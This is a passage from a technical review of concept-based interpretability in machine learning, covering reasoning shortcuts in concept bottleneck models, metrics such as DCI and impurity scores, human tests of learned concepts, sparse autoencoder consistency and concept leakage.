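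The same freedom exists in bird identification. Eight yes-or-no units can form 256 codes, so an extractor could assign each of 200 species a unique arbitrary code. A label predictor with a table of these codes would identify every species correctly, even if none of the units matched anything a birdwatcher could describe. Species labels alone would not rule out any of these codes, though a linear label predictor and a sparsity penalty would rule out some.

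### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Their formula covers deterministic pairs, in which α gives a single set of concept values for each input combination and β gives a single label:

number of shortcuts = (pairs of α and β that predict every training label) − (pairs with the intended semantics)

A small example, not taken from the paper, lets us apply the formula by hand. A staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. The lamp's state is therefore the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no concepts, "top switch up" and "bottom switch up". A model learns to predict whether the lamp is on, given a photograph of both switches but no concept labels.

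There are four combinations of switch positions, and the extractor can turn each of them into any of four pairs of concept values. The label predictor then assigns "on" or "off" to each pair of concept values. Suppose it assigns "on" to k of the four pairs. The two switch combinations that turn the lamp on must each go to one of those k pairs, and the two that turn it off must each go to one of the other 4 − k. That allows k² × (4 − k)² extractors for each label predictor:

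| Pairs of concept values assigned "on" (k) | Possible label predictors | Extractors that work with each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 36 |

If k is 0 or 4, the model gives the same answer for every input, so it cannot always be right. The other values of k give 168 combinations of extractor and label predictor that predict the lamp perfectly. Only 8 of these have the intended semantics, because there are two possible orders for the concepts and two ways to name the values of each (2 × 2 × 2). The other 160 are shortcuts. In 64 of them, one of the learned concepts is whether the lamp is on or off, and the label predictor ignores the other concept. Labels for one of the switches would rule out nearly all the shortcuts.

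The result changes if each switch has its own photograph and its own extractor. Each extractor can then output the switch's position, output the opposite, or give the same one of the two answers every time. A fixed answer loses the switch's position, which the lamp depends on, so only the first two options work. That leaves four combinations of extractors, all with the intended semantics. Each combination works with exactly one label predictor.

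Processing inputs separately doesn't always remove the shortcuts. In the digit task, an extractor that processes one digit at a time can still map all even digits to one symbol and all odd digits to another. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts that remain with separate processing in smaller versions of this task. In one version with a few digits, there were about 60 shortcuts when the model was given the correct rule and about 110,000 when it had to learn the rule. In the largest version they counted, there were about 260,000 and 5 × 10²⁰, respectively.

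These figures exaggerate the effect of learning the rule, because many of the shortcuts differ only in how the label predictor treats concept values that the extractor never produces. If we count shortcuts that differ only in this way as one, the second figure falls to about 127 in the first comparison and about 4.2 million in the second. The same correction reduces the 160 shortcuts in the lamp example to 76. Learning the rule still adds many shortcuts, but the increase is fewer orders of magnitude.

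### When task labels are enough

Some tasks, such as predicting the sum of two digits instead of whether it is odd, have no shortcuts. If the extractor mapped 3 and 4 to the same symbol, the label predictor would receive the same input for (3, 0) and (4, 0), although their sums are different. The same argument applies to any two digits, so each digit needs its own symbol. A label can rule out shortcuts even if it contains less information than the concepts. The 19 possible sums carry at most 4.2 bits, while a pair of digits can carry 6.6.

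This argument depends on having enough different training pairs. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Reading the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1 would also give 5, so even addition leaves the digits ambiguous with this training set.

The main theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues says when a model is guaranteed to learn the intended semantics from task labels. It has five conditions:

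- Each input determines its true concept values without ambiguity.
- The true concept values determine the label.
- The task has no deterministic shortcuts, according to the formula above.
- The model fits the data perfectly.
- The label predictor cannot gain confidence by receiving a mixture of concept values. If two sets of values lead to different labels, a mixture of them must not produce a more confident prediction than the more confident of the two does alone.

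The last condition prevents a model from using soft scores to get around the limits on hard concepts. It holds for several models that combine neural networks with logic. It also holds for CBMs with a linear label predictor when the weights are large enough to make each prediction nearly certain, but it can fail when the weights are smaller.

The conditions are hard to meet with photographs. A bird facing away from the camera may have a red breast that the photograph doesn't show, which violates the first condition. An incomplete set of concepts violates the second. The third is hard to check because the formula requires knowing the true concepts and which combinations of them appear in the training data.

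### Which concepts models learn in practice

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists, so Bortolotti and colleagues tested six models on three tasks. Two were the digit tasks, predicting the sum and predicting whether it is odd, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. The third used Clevr, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. They used only scenes with two to four objects and only three classes, each defined by a rule such as "there is a large cube and a large cylinder". The concepts were the shape, colour, material and size of each object.

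Only one model, DeepProbLog, had the correct rule built in. The others had to learn a rule:

- a CBM trained without concept labels
- SENN, with its reconstruction penalty but without its stability and sparsity penalties
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL), which stores its rule as a table with an answer for each combination of concept values
- DPL\*, a version of DSL that uses probabilities
- bears\*, which combines several concept extractors with one learned rule

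All of them processed each digit or object separately. Because the learned concepts had no names, the researchers matched them to the true ones in the way that gave the highest total correlation. They then measured the quality of the predictions with F1, where 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Model | Sum: task | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: task | Odd or even: concepts | Clevr: task | Clevr: concepts |
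|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| CBM without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | not reported | not reported |
| DPL\* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| bears\* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |

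The sum task has no shortcuts, and most models learned the digits well. On the other two tasks, the models predicted the labels almost as well or better, but none had a concept score above 0.5, not even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule.

The scores of 0.07 are what we would expect if a model used one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd digits. Each symbol can match only one of the five digits it covers, which gives an F1 of 1/3 for that digit. The other eight digits score zero, so the average over ten digits is 0.067. The researchers also measured collapse, the extent to which a model merges different concept values. It was 0.80 for both DSL and DPL\*, which also fits a model that uses two symbols instead of ten. They attribute the collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complicated ones.

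To test the learned rules, the researchers gave the label predictors the true digits. On the odd-or-even task, the predictors did no better than chance, with F1 scores from 0.36 to 0.54. If a model uses only two symbols, just 4 of the 100 entries in its table affect its training predictions, so training gives no reason to expect the other 96 to be right.

SENN was unusual because it barely merged any digits, with a collapse score of 0.01, but its concept score was only 0.49. A model can use all ten symbols without assigning one to each digit, for example if it gives different symbols to different ways of writing a 7. Bortolotti and colleagues think SENN avoided collapse because its label predictor is more flexible, not because of its reconstruction penalty.

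In the sum task, the CBM's training included a small extra term that encouraged it to use its symbols evenly. Without that term, its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74, though its task score was still 0.98. The theorem's guarantee applies only to models that fit the data perfectly, so a small shortfall in task accuracy may leave room for much larger errors in the concepts.

### Attempts to prevent shortcuts

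In theory, several changes to training should help. A reconstruction penalty makes the extractor less likely to merge digits, because a decoder cannot redraw a 2 given only that the digit was even. Maximising the entropy of the concept scores makes the model more likely to use all its symbols. Contrastive training on altered copies of each image should make the concepts less sensitive to handwriting style. Training on several tasks that share concepts rules out any extractor that works for only one of them, although enough suitable tasks can be hard to find.

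Bortolotti and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy and contrastive training on the odd-or-even task, separately and together, with the CBM and DPL\*. They also varied how many of the ten digits had concept labels, adding two at a time. More concept labels improved the concepts and the rule and reduced collapse. With the amount of labelling held constant, none of the three methods improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination, though contrastive training did reduce collapse. They found a similar pattern on Clevr, where they tested only contrastive training because it had worked best on the digits.

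Perfect reconstruction should make it impossible to merge digits, but only if the concept scores and the information about handwriting style are kept separate. In these experiments, the decoder received style variables as well as the concept scores. If those variables also revealed which digit was in the image, the decoder could redraw it without the concept scores, which may explain why reconstruction failed to prevent merging.

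Teaching the rule directly, by giving the label predictor the true digits along with the correct answer, did not improve the concepts either. It can make the label predictor correct, but DeepProbLog's results show that a model can learn the wrong concepts even when its rule is correct.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained the CBM on the biased version of the task, which has no pairs with an even digit before an odd one. They then tested it on the missing pairs:

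| Training labels in addition to the task labels | Task F1 on familiar kinds of pair | Task F1 on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is much worse than guessing, and the subtraction shortcut would produce it. Concept labels for every digit were not enough to fix the problem, because a model that reads the digits correctly still has no training examples of how to combine an even digit with a later odd one. Only the model with both kinds of extra label did well on the missing pairs. But when the researchers tested its label predictor separately on the true digits of those pairs, its F1 averaged 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

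## Testing whether self-discovered concepts match human ones

To find out whether an unnamed unit detects red breasts, researchers need labels for "red breast" on some test images, even if training used none. Labelling a test set takes much less work than labelling a training set, but the usual measures of agreement with human concepts all depend on labels, including matching, the DCI score, the impurity scores and the causal definition of alignment below. Without labels, researchers can either ask people to learn a concept from examples or compare one trained model with another.

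### Matching units to concepts

To score their models' concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues used the one-to-one matching of units to digits with the highest total correlation. Suppose a bird model has three units, and a labelled test set gives these correlations, ignoring sign:

| | Red breast | White belly | Striped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Unit 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
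| Unit 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A greedy method takes the highest number first, so it matches unit 1 with "red breast". It then matches unit 3 with "striped back", which leaves "white belly" for unit 2. The total is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.80. Matching unit 1 with "white belly" and unit 2 with "red breast" instead raises the total to 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.25, the highest of the six possible matchings. Ten units would have about 3.6 million possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

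In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) instead match units to concepts greedily, using how well each unit predicts each concept rather than correlation.

Either method will assign a unit to every concept, even if no unit detects it, so a matching is of little use without the scores of the matched pairs. With thousands of units and a small test set, some units will also correlate with a concept by chance. Choosing the matches on one part of the labelled data and measuring agreement on another keeps these chance correlations from inflating the scores.

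The best matching can also hide a mixed unit. Unit 1 is matched to "white belly" but correlates even more strongly with "red breast". Detecting this requires a measure that uses the unit's whole row of correlations.

### The DCI disentanglement score

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. As Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, explain, the calculation starts by training a second model, called a probe, to predict the true concept values from all the units together. The researcher then records how important each unit was for predicting each concept and divides each unit's row by its total, so that it sums to 1. For unit i and K concepts, the disentanglement score is:

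Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ

H is the entropy of the row, with logarithms to base K so that its maximum is 1. For three concepts:

- An even row, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), has an entropy of 1, so the unit scores 0.
- A peaked row, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.203 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.096 = 0.58, so the unit scores 0.42.
- A row of (1, 0, 0) has no entropy, so the unit scores 1.

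The model's overall score is the average over units, weighted by their importance. Completeness measures whether one unit or several capture a concept, using the same formula on columns. (This differs from completeness in the sense of holding all the information the task needs.) Informativeness is how accurately the probe predicts the concepts.

A score of 0.42 may seem low for a unit that is eight times as important for one concept as for either of the others. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy for this reason. A unit that reflects one factor well and the rest equally poorly should score highly, but spreading the remainder evenly raises the entropy and so lowers the score. Changing our peaked row to (0.8, 0.2, 0) would raise the score to 0.54, although the main concept would be no more dominant. The 2019 paper constructs a good representation that scores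 only 0.6.

A representation can also score low on disentanglement and still contain all the information. In the earlier example of objects with a size and a brightness, the rotated factors u and v each depend equally on both properties, so they score 0 for disentanglement, but a linear probe could still recover size and brightness perfectly. Eastwood and Williams's three measures therefore need to be read together. Eastwood and colleagues add a fourth, explicitness, which measures how complex a probe has to be to extract the information.

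They also prove that when disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, each unit corresponds to one true factor, apart from their order and a reversible change of scale. The proof assumes that there are as many units as concepts and that a unit has zero importance only if the probe ignores it. Bortolotti and colleagues allow much the same harmless differences in a model with the intended semantics.

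*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies these measures beyond the autoencoders they were designed for, to features that interpretability methods extract from trained networks.

### Impurity scores

A DCI probe receives every unit at once, so it may not use the extra information that one unit carries about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues look for that information by testing each unit separately. They call a unit pure if it predicts the other concepts only as well as its own concept's true value does.

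Prediction quality is measured by the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the concept than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For every unit i and concept j, the researchers train a small neural network to predict concept j from unit i alone. They put the resulting AUCs in a table, π(ĉ, c), then make a second table, π(c, c), by predicting each concept from the true values of the others. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures the distance between the tables:

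OIS = 2 · ‖ π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c) ‖ / k

Here k is the number of concepts, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Each difference is at most 0.5, so the factor of 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose "red breast" and "white belly" often occur together, so the true value of either predicts the other with an AUC of 0.60. In a learned model, both units predict their own concept with an AUC of 0.95. The white-belly unit predicts "red breast" at 0.60, as it should, but the red-breast unit predicts "white belly" at 0.80. Subtracting the AUCs for the true values, which are 1 when a concept predicts itself, gives differences of −0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0.20. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.21, and 2/k is 1, so the OIS is 0.21. The subtraction keeps a real correlation between the concepts from raising the score.

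However, squaring the differences removes their signs, so the score rises both when a unit has too little information about its own concept and when it has too much about another. A high OIS can therefore reflect misalignment, leakage or both.

Information about a concept can also be spread thinly over many units. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this by removing the units whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold and predicting the concept from the rest. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means the units hold no usable information about the concepts, and a value of 1 means seemingly unrelated units predict every concept perfectly.

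To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 3,000 examples with five correlated yes-or-no concepts and built two sets of soft concept values by hand. In the pure set, each absent concept got a random value between 0 and 0.05, and each present concept got one between 0.95 and 1. The impure set used the same ranges but divided each into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts. Rounding an impure value still gives the correct answer for its own concept, but anyone who knows the bands can also use that value to identify the other four.

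| Measure | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

DCI barely changed, probably because its probe could predict each concept from that concept's own score without using the bands. The oracle score rose almost fivefold but still understates the problem. Because the concepts were correlated, the true value of one predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. Networks that fully decoded the bands would have reached an AUC of 1 and an OIS of about 75%, so the small networks evidently recovered only part of the hidden information. The pure set's niche score of 66% probably reflects the correlations between the concepts, since the NIS calculation does not subtract a second table.

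Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of supervision on synthetic data, including Shapes3D. Jointly trained CBMs, which used concept labels, learned the purest concepts. SENN and the completeness-aware concept discovery method, which used only task labels, had relatively high oracle impurity because information about each true concept was spread over several units. All the concept-learning models predicted the task about equally well, so task accuracy did not reflect this difference.

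Labels alone did not guarantee pure concepts, though. Concept whitening, which uses labelled examples to align a network's internal directions with concepts, was about as impure as the methods without labels, or worse, so the advantage of labels depends on how a model uses them. Some autoencoders trained with no labels at all had lower oracle impurity than SENN.

Impurity scores remain in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but they only compare a unit's output with the labels. They can therefore miss when a model predicts a concept from the wrong part of an image, such as inferring the colour of a bird's breast from its head. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested this on scenes with two objects and found that the oracle and niche impurity scores failed to separate models that did this a lot from those that did it only a little.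 Detecting the problem requires changing parts of the input and observing how the model's concept scores respond.

### Alignment as a causal property

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) makes the distinction between correlating with a concept and responding to it central to its definition of alignment. In photographs of grosbeaks, red breasts and black backs usually appear together, so a unit that detects black backs will correlate with "red breast". Changing the back while keeping the breast the same would show which of the two the unit responds to.

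Marconato and colleagues compare this to giving a person a set of knobs, each of which controls one property of the image. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the units. If only one unit moves, its name is obvious. Formally, let G₁, …, Gₙ be the properties that generate an image. A unit's score Mⱼ is aligned if it can be written as:

Mⱼ = μⱼ( G_π(j), Nⱼ )

Here π(j) picks out the property that unit j is matched with, μⱼ is a function that turns the property's value into a score, and Nⱼ is independent random noise. The definition adds two conditions:

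- As long as the matched property stays fixed, the score doesn't change when someone forcibly changes any of the others.
- When the matched property increases, the average score always rises or always falls.

The condition on the other properties is equivalent to disentanglement, which can be tested numerically. The test fixes one property, changes the others and measures how far the distribution of the unit's scores shifts. The shift is zero if the other properties have no effect on the unit's scores once the first is fixed.

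A disentangled unit's score must also rise or fall steadily with the property it matches. Otherwise, a unit that depends only on an object's size could give small objects a high score, medium ones a low score and large ones a middling score, and size would be hard to read from the score. For a yes-or-no concept, the condition means that the average score differs between images with the concept and images without it. Two units can match the same property, because a person can still trace both back to it.

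The definition also applies to human concepts, which may differ from the properties that physically produced the image. For example, few people know about the biological processes that give a ripe apple its appearance, but almost anyone can use the concept "redness". Human concepts also vary between people. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A unit can therefore be aligned with one person's concepts and not another's.

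The practical difficulty is changing one property of an image at a time. A program that generates Shapes3D scenes can redraw an object in a different colour and leave everything else unchanged. With ordinary photographs, such as those of wild birds, researchers usually can't do this and have to rely on labels and correlations, which provide weaker evidence.

### Whether people can learn the concepts

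Labels can only show whether a unit matches something on the annotators' list. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) instead tested whether people could learn self-discovered concepts from examples. The concepts were clusters of ImageNet photographs, 3,000 from each of two self-supervised methods, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa forms clusters during training, while MoCo learns a representation that the researchers clustered afterwards.

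In each question, participants saw ten images from a cluster and chose which of two new images belonged with them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In total, 25,829 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered about 12,000 different questions, including a later set that used descriptions. Three people answered each question. People scored 99.0% on a baseline of 20 human-labelled ImageNet classes.

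The researchers also calculated how closely each cluster matched ImageNet's labels. Their purity score is 1 if all the images in a cluster have the same label and falls towards 0 as the labels become more varied. They sampled ten clusters from each of seven purity ranges, four of which appear here:

| Purity | SeLa, random alternative | MoCo, random alternative | SeLa, similar alternative | MoCo, similar alternative |
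|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 89.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

When the wrong answer was a random image, people did almost as well on moderately pure clusters as on ImageNet's classes. Many self-discovered groupings therefore made sense to people even though they didn't match a label. But this test is easy, because someone who notices only that a cluster contains dogs can reject a picture of a ship without knowing which dogs belong.

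When the wrong answer came from the most similar cluster, scores fell to between 55% and 75%, so people often could not tell similar clusters apart. Laina and colleagues suggest that the methods divided the images too finely, with three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels. They did not run this harder test on ImageNet's classes, so we don't know how much of the drop would also occur with human categories.

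They then replaced the ten example images with a short written description. With descriptions written by people, scores were between 94% and 99% for clusters with purity above 0.4, similar to the 95.6% people achieved with ImageNet's class names. Descriptions from an automatic captioning system did nearly as well. For the least pure SeLa clusters, written descriptions worked better than examples (84.2% versus 71.8%), because a phrase like "low quality photo" can be clearer than ten blurry pictures of different subjects.

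These results concern groups of whole images, while a bottleneck unit may respond to a much smaller detail. But they show that researchers can test a concept's meaning objectively by counting correct answers, without asking people whether it seems interpretable.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same units twice

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of units, so retraining it and checking whether the same units appear takes less effort than testing people. This check requires no concept labels, but agreement between two runs wouldn't prove that their units match human concepts.

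In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 units and were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to match the units twice, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

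Only 42% of the units were shared. In an SAE with about 131,000 units trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. As more SAEs were trained, the share of units with a counterpart in at least one other SAE rose slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's units still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the units without counterparts were still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each unit and scored how well the description distinguished text that activated the unit from text that didn't. Shared units scored higher on average, but many of the others also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run can therefore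 miss concepts that people would understand.

How much the SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding units reduced it. SAEs that encourage sparsity with a penalty on the activations were more consistent than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty found that more than 90% of units were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a definitive list of its concepts.

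Other researchers interpret the disagreement less pessimistically, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces covered by SAE units are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable units contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur between runs. This resembles the ambiguity between size and brightness and their rotated versions, where two models can have the same plane but different axes within it. The recurring subspaces explain why the units differ, but a user who wants to name one axis still has to choose between the possible axes.

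Ghosh and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects the units. Using three language models and four kinds of SAE, they compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of units strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for different seeds, because the amount of data varied.

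Other measures changed much less. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and so was accuracy in a test that uses labels to find the single unit that best detects a known concept. Two SAEs can thus share almost no units and still detect the concepts on a researcher's list about equally well. Descriptions written by a language model did not consistently improve with more data either, so readable units don't guarantee that another run would find the same ones.

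A readable unit may also have exceptions that the human concept does not. Paulo and Belrose describe a problem called absorption, in which a unit for words starting with "L" fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific unit for "lion" activates instead. Someone who named the general unit from its strongest examples would not notice the missing cases.

When labels for a concept exist, researchers can train a detector for it directly on the network's activity. Two studies from 2025 compared SAEs with this approach in language models. In AxBench, simple methods trained on labels detected concepts better than SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAEs to standard detectors did not consistently improve detection, even when labels were scarce or noisy.

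One response is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong job. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this case in the title of a 2025 paper cited by *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026): "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Making this argument means conceding that labels are better for detecting concepts people can already name. Success at discovery is also harder to measure, because unknown concepts have no labels.

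### Conflicts between human concepts and a model's own

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect when a set of human concepts is missing something. They begin with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. Moving closer to one pole normally means moving away from the other, but on a round Earth, going below the surface shortens both distances. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

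To look for such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same internal activity of a larger network: a CBM on the known concepts, an SAE without labels and an ordinary classifier for the task. Each CBM concept and each SAE unit has a direction in that activity. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an SAE unit. The three are frustrated if:

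sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For example, suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.3, and a unit for depth has similarities of −0.5 and −0.6 with them. The product of the unit's two similarities is +0.30, which has the opposite sign to −0.3, so the three conflict. The frustration score for a pair of known concepts is the largest such product, ignoring sign, among all the SAE units that conflict with them, or 0 if none do.

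The similarities are not ordinary cosines, because many directions in a network have nothing to do with the task. The researchers weight each direction by how strongly it affects the classifier's prediction, using the matrix:

F = average of p(1 − p) · g gᵀ

Here p is the classifier's probability for one of two classes, and g is the gradient of its raw score with respect to the network's activity. The average is over inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. The weighted similarity between directions q and d is qᵀFd divided by the product of their weighted lengths.

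In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, this measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.0054, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). Ordinary cosine similarity did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.118). In 600 further synthetic datasets, CBMs were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them, while ordinary classifiers showed no significant difference. The conflict also made the CBMs' scores for the known concepts less accurate.

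The researchers then tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. The other was telling gulls from terns in CUB, where the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one CBM on the two known concepts and another on all three. Including the third concept reduced the frustration between the other two in both tasks.

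The evidence from the real tasks is modest. The p-value in each was 0.0488, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, and came from ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers had also chosen the hidden concepts in advance because their correlations formed the right pattern. The experiments show that adding a known missing concept can reduce the conflict, but they don't yet show that the method can lead people to a concept they hadn't thought of. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes linear relationships and that picking the most strongly conflicting SAE unit is only one option.

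### Useful concepts that nobody has labelled

A unit that matches no human label may be a meaningless mixture, or it may detect something real that the annotators left out. The traveller's missing concept of depth helps to find a location, but it would score badly on any test that compared it only with distances to the poles. Matching, DCI and the impurity scores cannot distinguish these two cases, because they compare units only with the labelled concepts.

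ImageNet, for example, has a single label for volleyball, but SeLa put indoor and beach volleyball in separate clusters. It also separated portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal. Laina and colleagues point out that people can easily recognise these differences and that the automatic descriptions captured them too. The volleyball split is unnecessary by ImageNet's labels, but someone sorting sports photographs might need it.

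Such a concept still has to pass some test, or any unexplained unit could count as a discovery. As in the cluster experiments, people can try to learn the concept from examples, including examples from its closest neighbours. If they succeed, they can label new images for it and check whether the unit's output matches their labels and whether the concept improves predictions. The concept is then a human one, so measures that depend on labels also apply to it.

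## How concept leakage arises, with and without labels

Concept labels don't limit what else a score can encode, so a unit trained on labels for "red breast" can classify every image correctly and still encode the colour of the bird's back. Such leakage has several causes, which often act together. Soft scores can hold extra information, the concept set may lack something the task needs, concepts may be correlated, and training may favour any information that helps the label predictor.

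### Room to spare in a soft score

Mahinpei and colleagues explain geometrically why scores for "is a four" and "is a five" helped separate odd digits from even ones in their experiment. An extractor in effect draws a boundary between images that have a concept and images that don't, and the score depends on an image's distance from that boundary. Two digits can both lie on the "no" side but at different distances, so their scores differ slightly. The scores for "four" and "five" correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction in which the images varied most. Position along that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

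How much information leaks depends on the model's design. In a simpler test, each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concept predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy, but a label predictor trained on the concept scores reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a model that used the features directly. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the label predictor's accuracy to 89.5%. Both experiments used sequential training, so training sequentially doesn't prevent leakage.

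Hard concepts remove most of this room. The survey by Sinha and Zhang claims the opposite, and credits Mahinpei and colleagues with finding that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. The original experiment points the other way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side on which an image fell as a meaningless concept. They then predicted whether a digit was even, using either the yes-or-no values or the soft scores:

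| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores were more accurate in every case, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. The survey may have misread the paper's separate warning that hard concepts can also carry more information than people expect. For example, a hundred meaningless hard concepts gave 78% accuracy. But that information is in the true values, so it isn't leakage.

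*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition, because developers train the concept extractor and the label predictor separately and pass only binary values between them. The separate training matters as much as the binary values, because a label predictor trained on the extractor's hard predictions could still learn from the extractor's mistakes, for example if the extractor wrongly predicted "red breast" mainly for one species.

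### Training that rewards extra information

In joint training, leaking useful information can lower the total loss. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that must separate cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concept values don't distinguish them. But the extractor could score fur at 0.95 and tail at 0.90 for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.90 adds about 0.08 bits to the concept loss, but if cats and dogs are equally common, it can reduce the task loss by one bit. With a smaller λ, the concept loss counts for less, so the total loss falls further.

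Havasi and colleagues saw this pattern in hospital records, where a model used 22 concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score used to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. When they reduced λ from 1 to 0.01, the share of cases with all 22 concepts right fell from 38.7% to 32.1%, but label accuracy stayed at 48%. On the CUB birds, the share with all 112 concepts right fell from 47.7% to 0.1%, while species accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.1%. This share can be near zero even when the average error is low, because a single wrong concept excludes a bird. If each concept were wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of birds would have all 112 right.

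Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, isolated the effect by reducing the knee x-ray model to one concept at a time. If the single unit carried only its named concept, the model should do no better than a predictor that receives the concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the errors in the arthritis grade (root mean square error) were:

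- 0.69 with the true value
- 0.68 with independent training
- 0.64 with sequential training
- 0.47 with joint training

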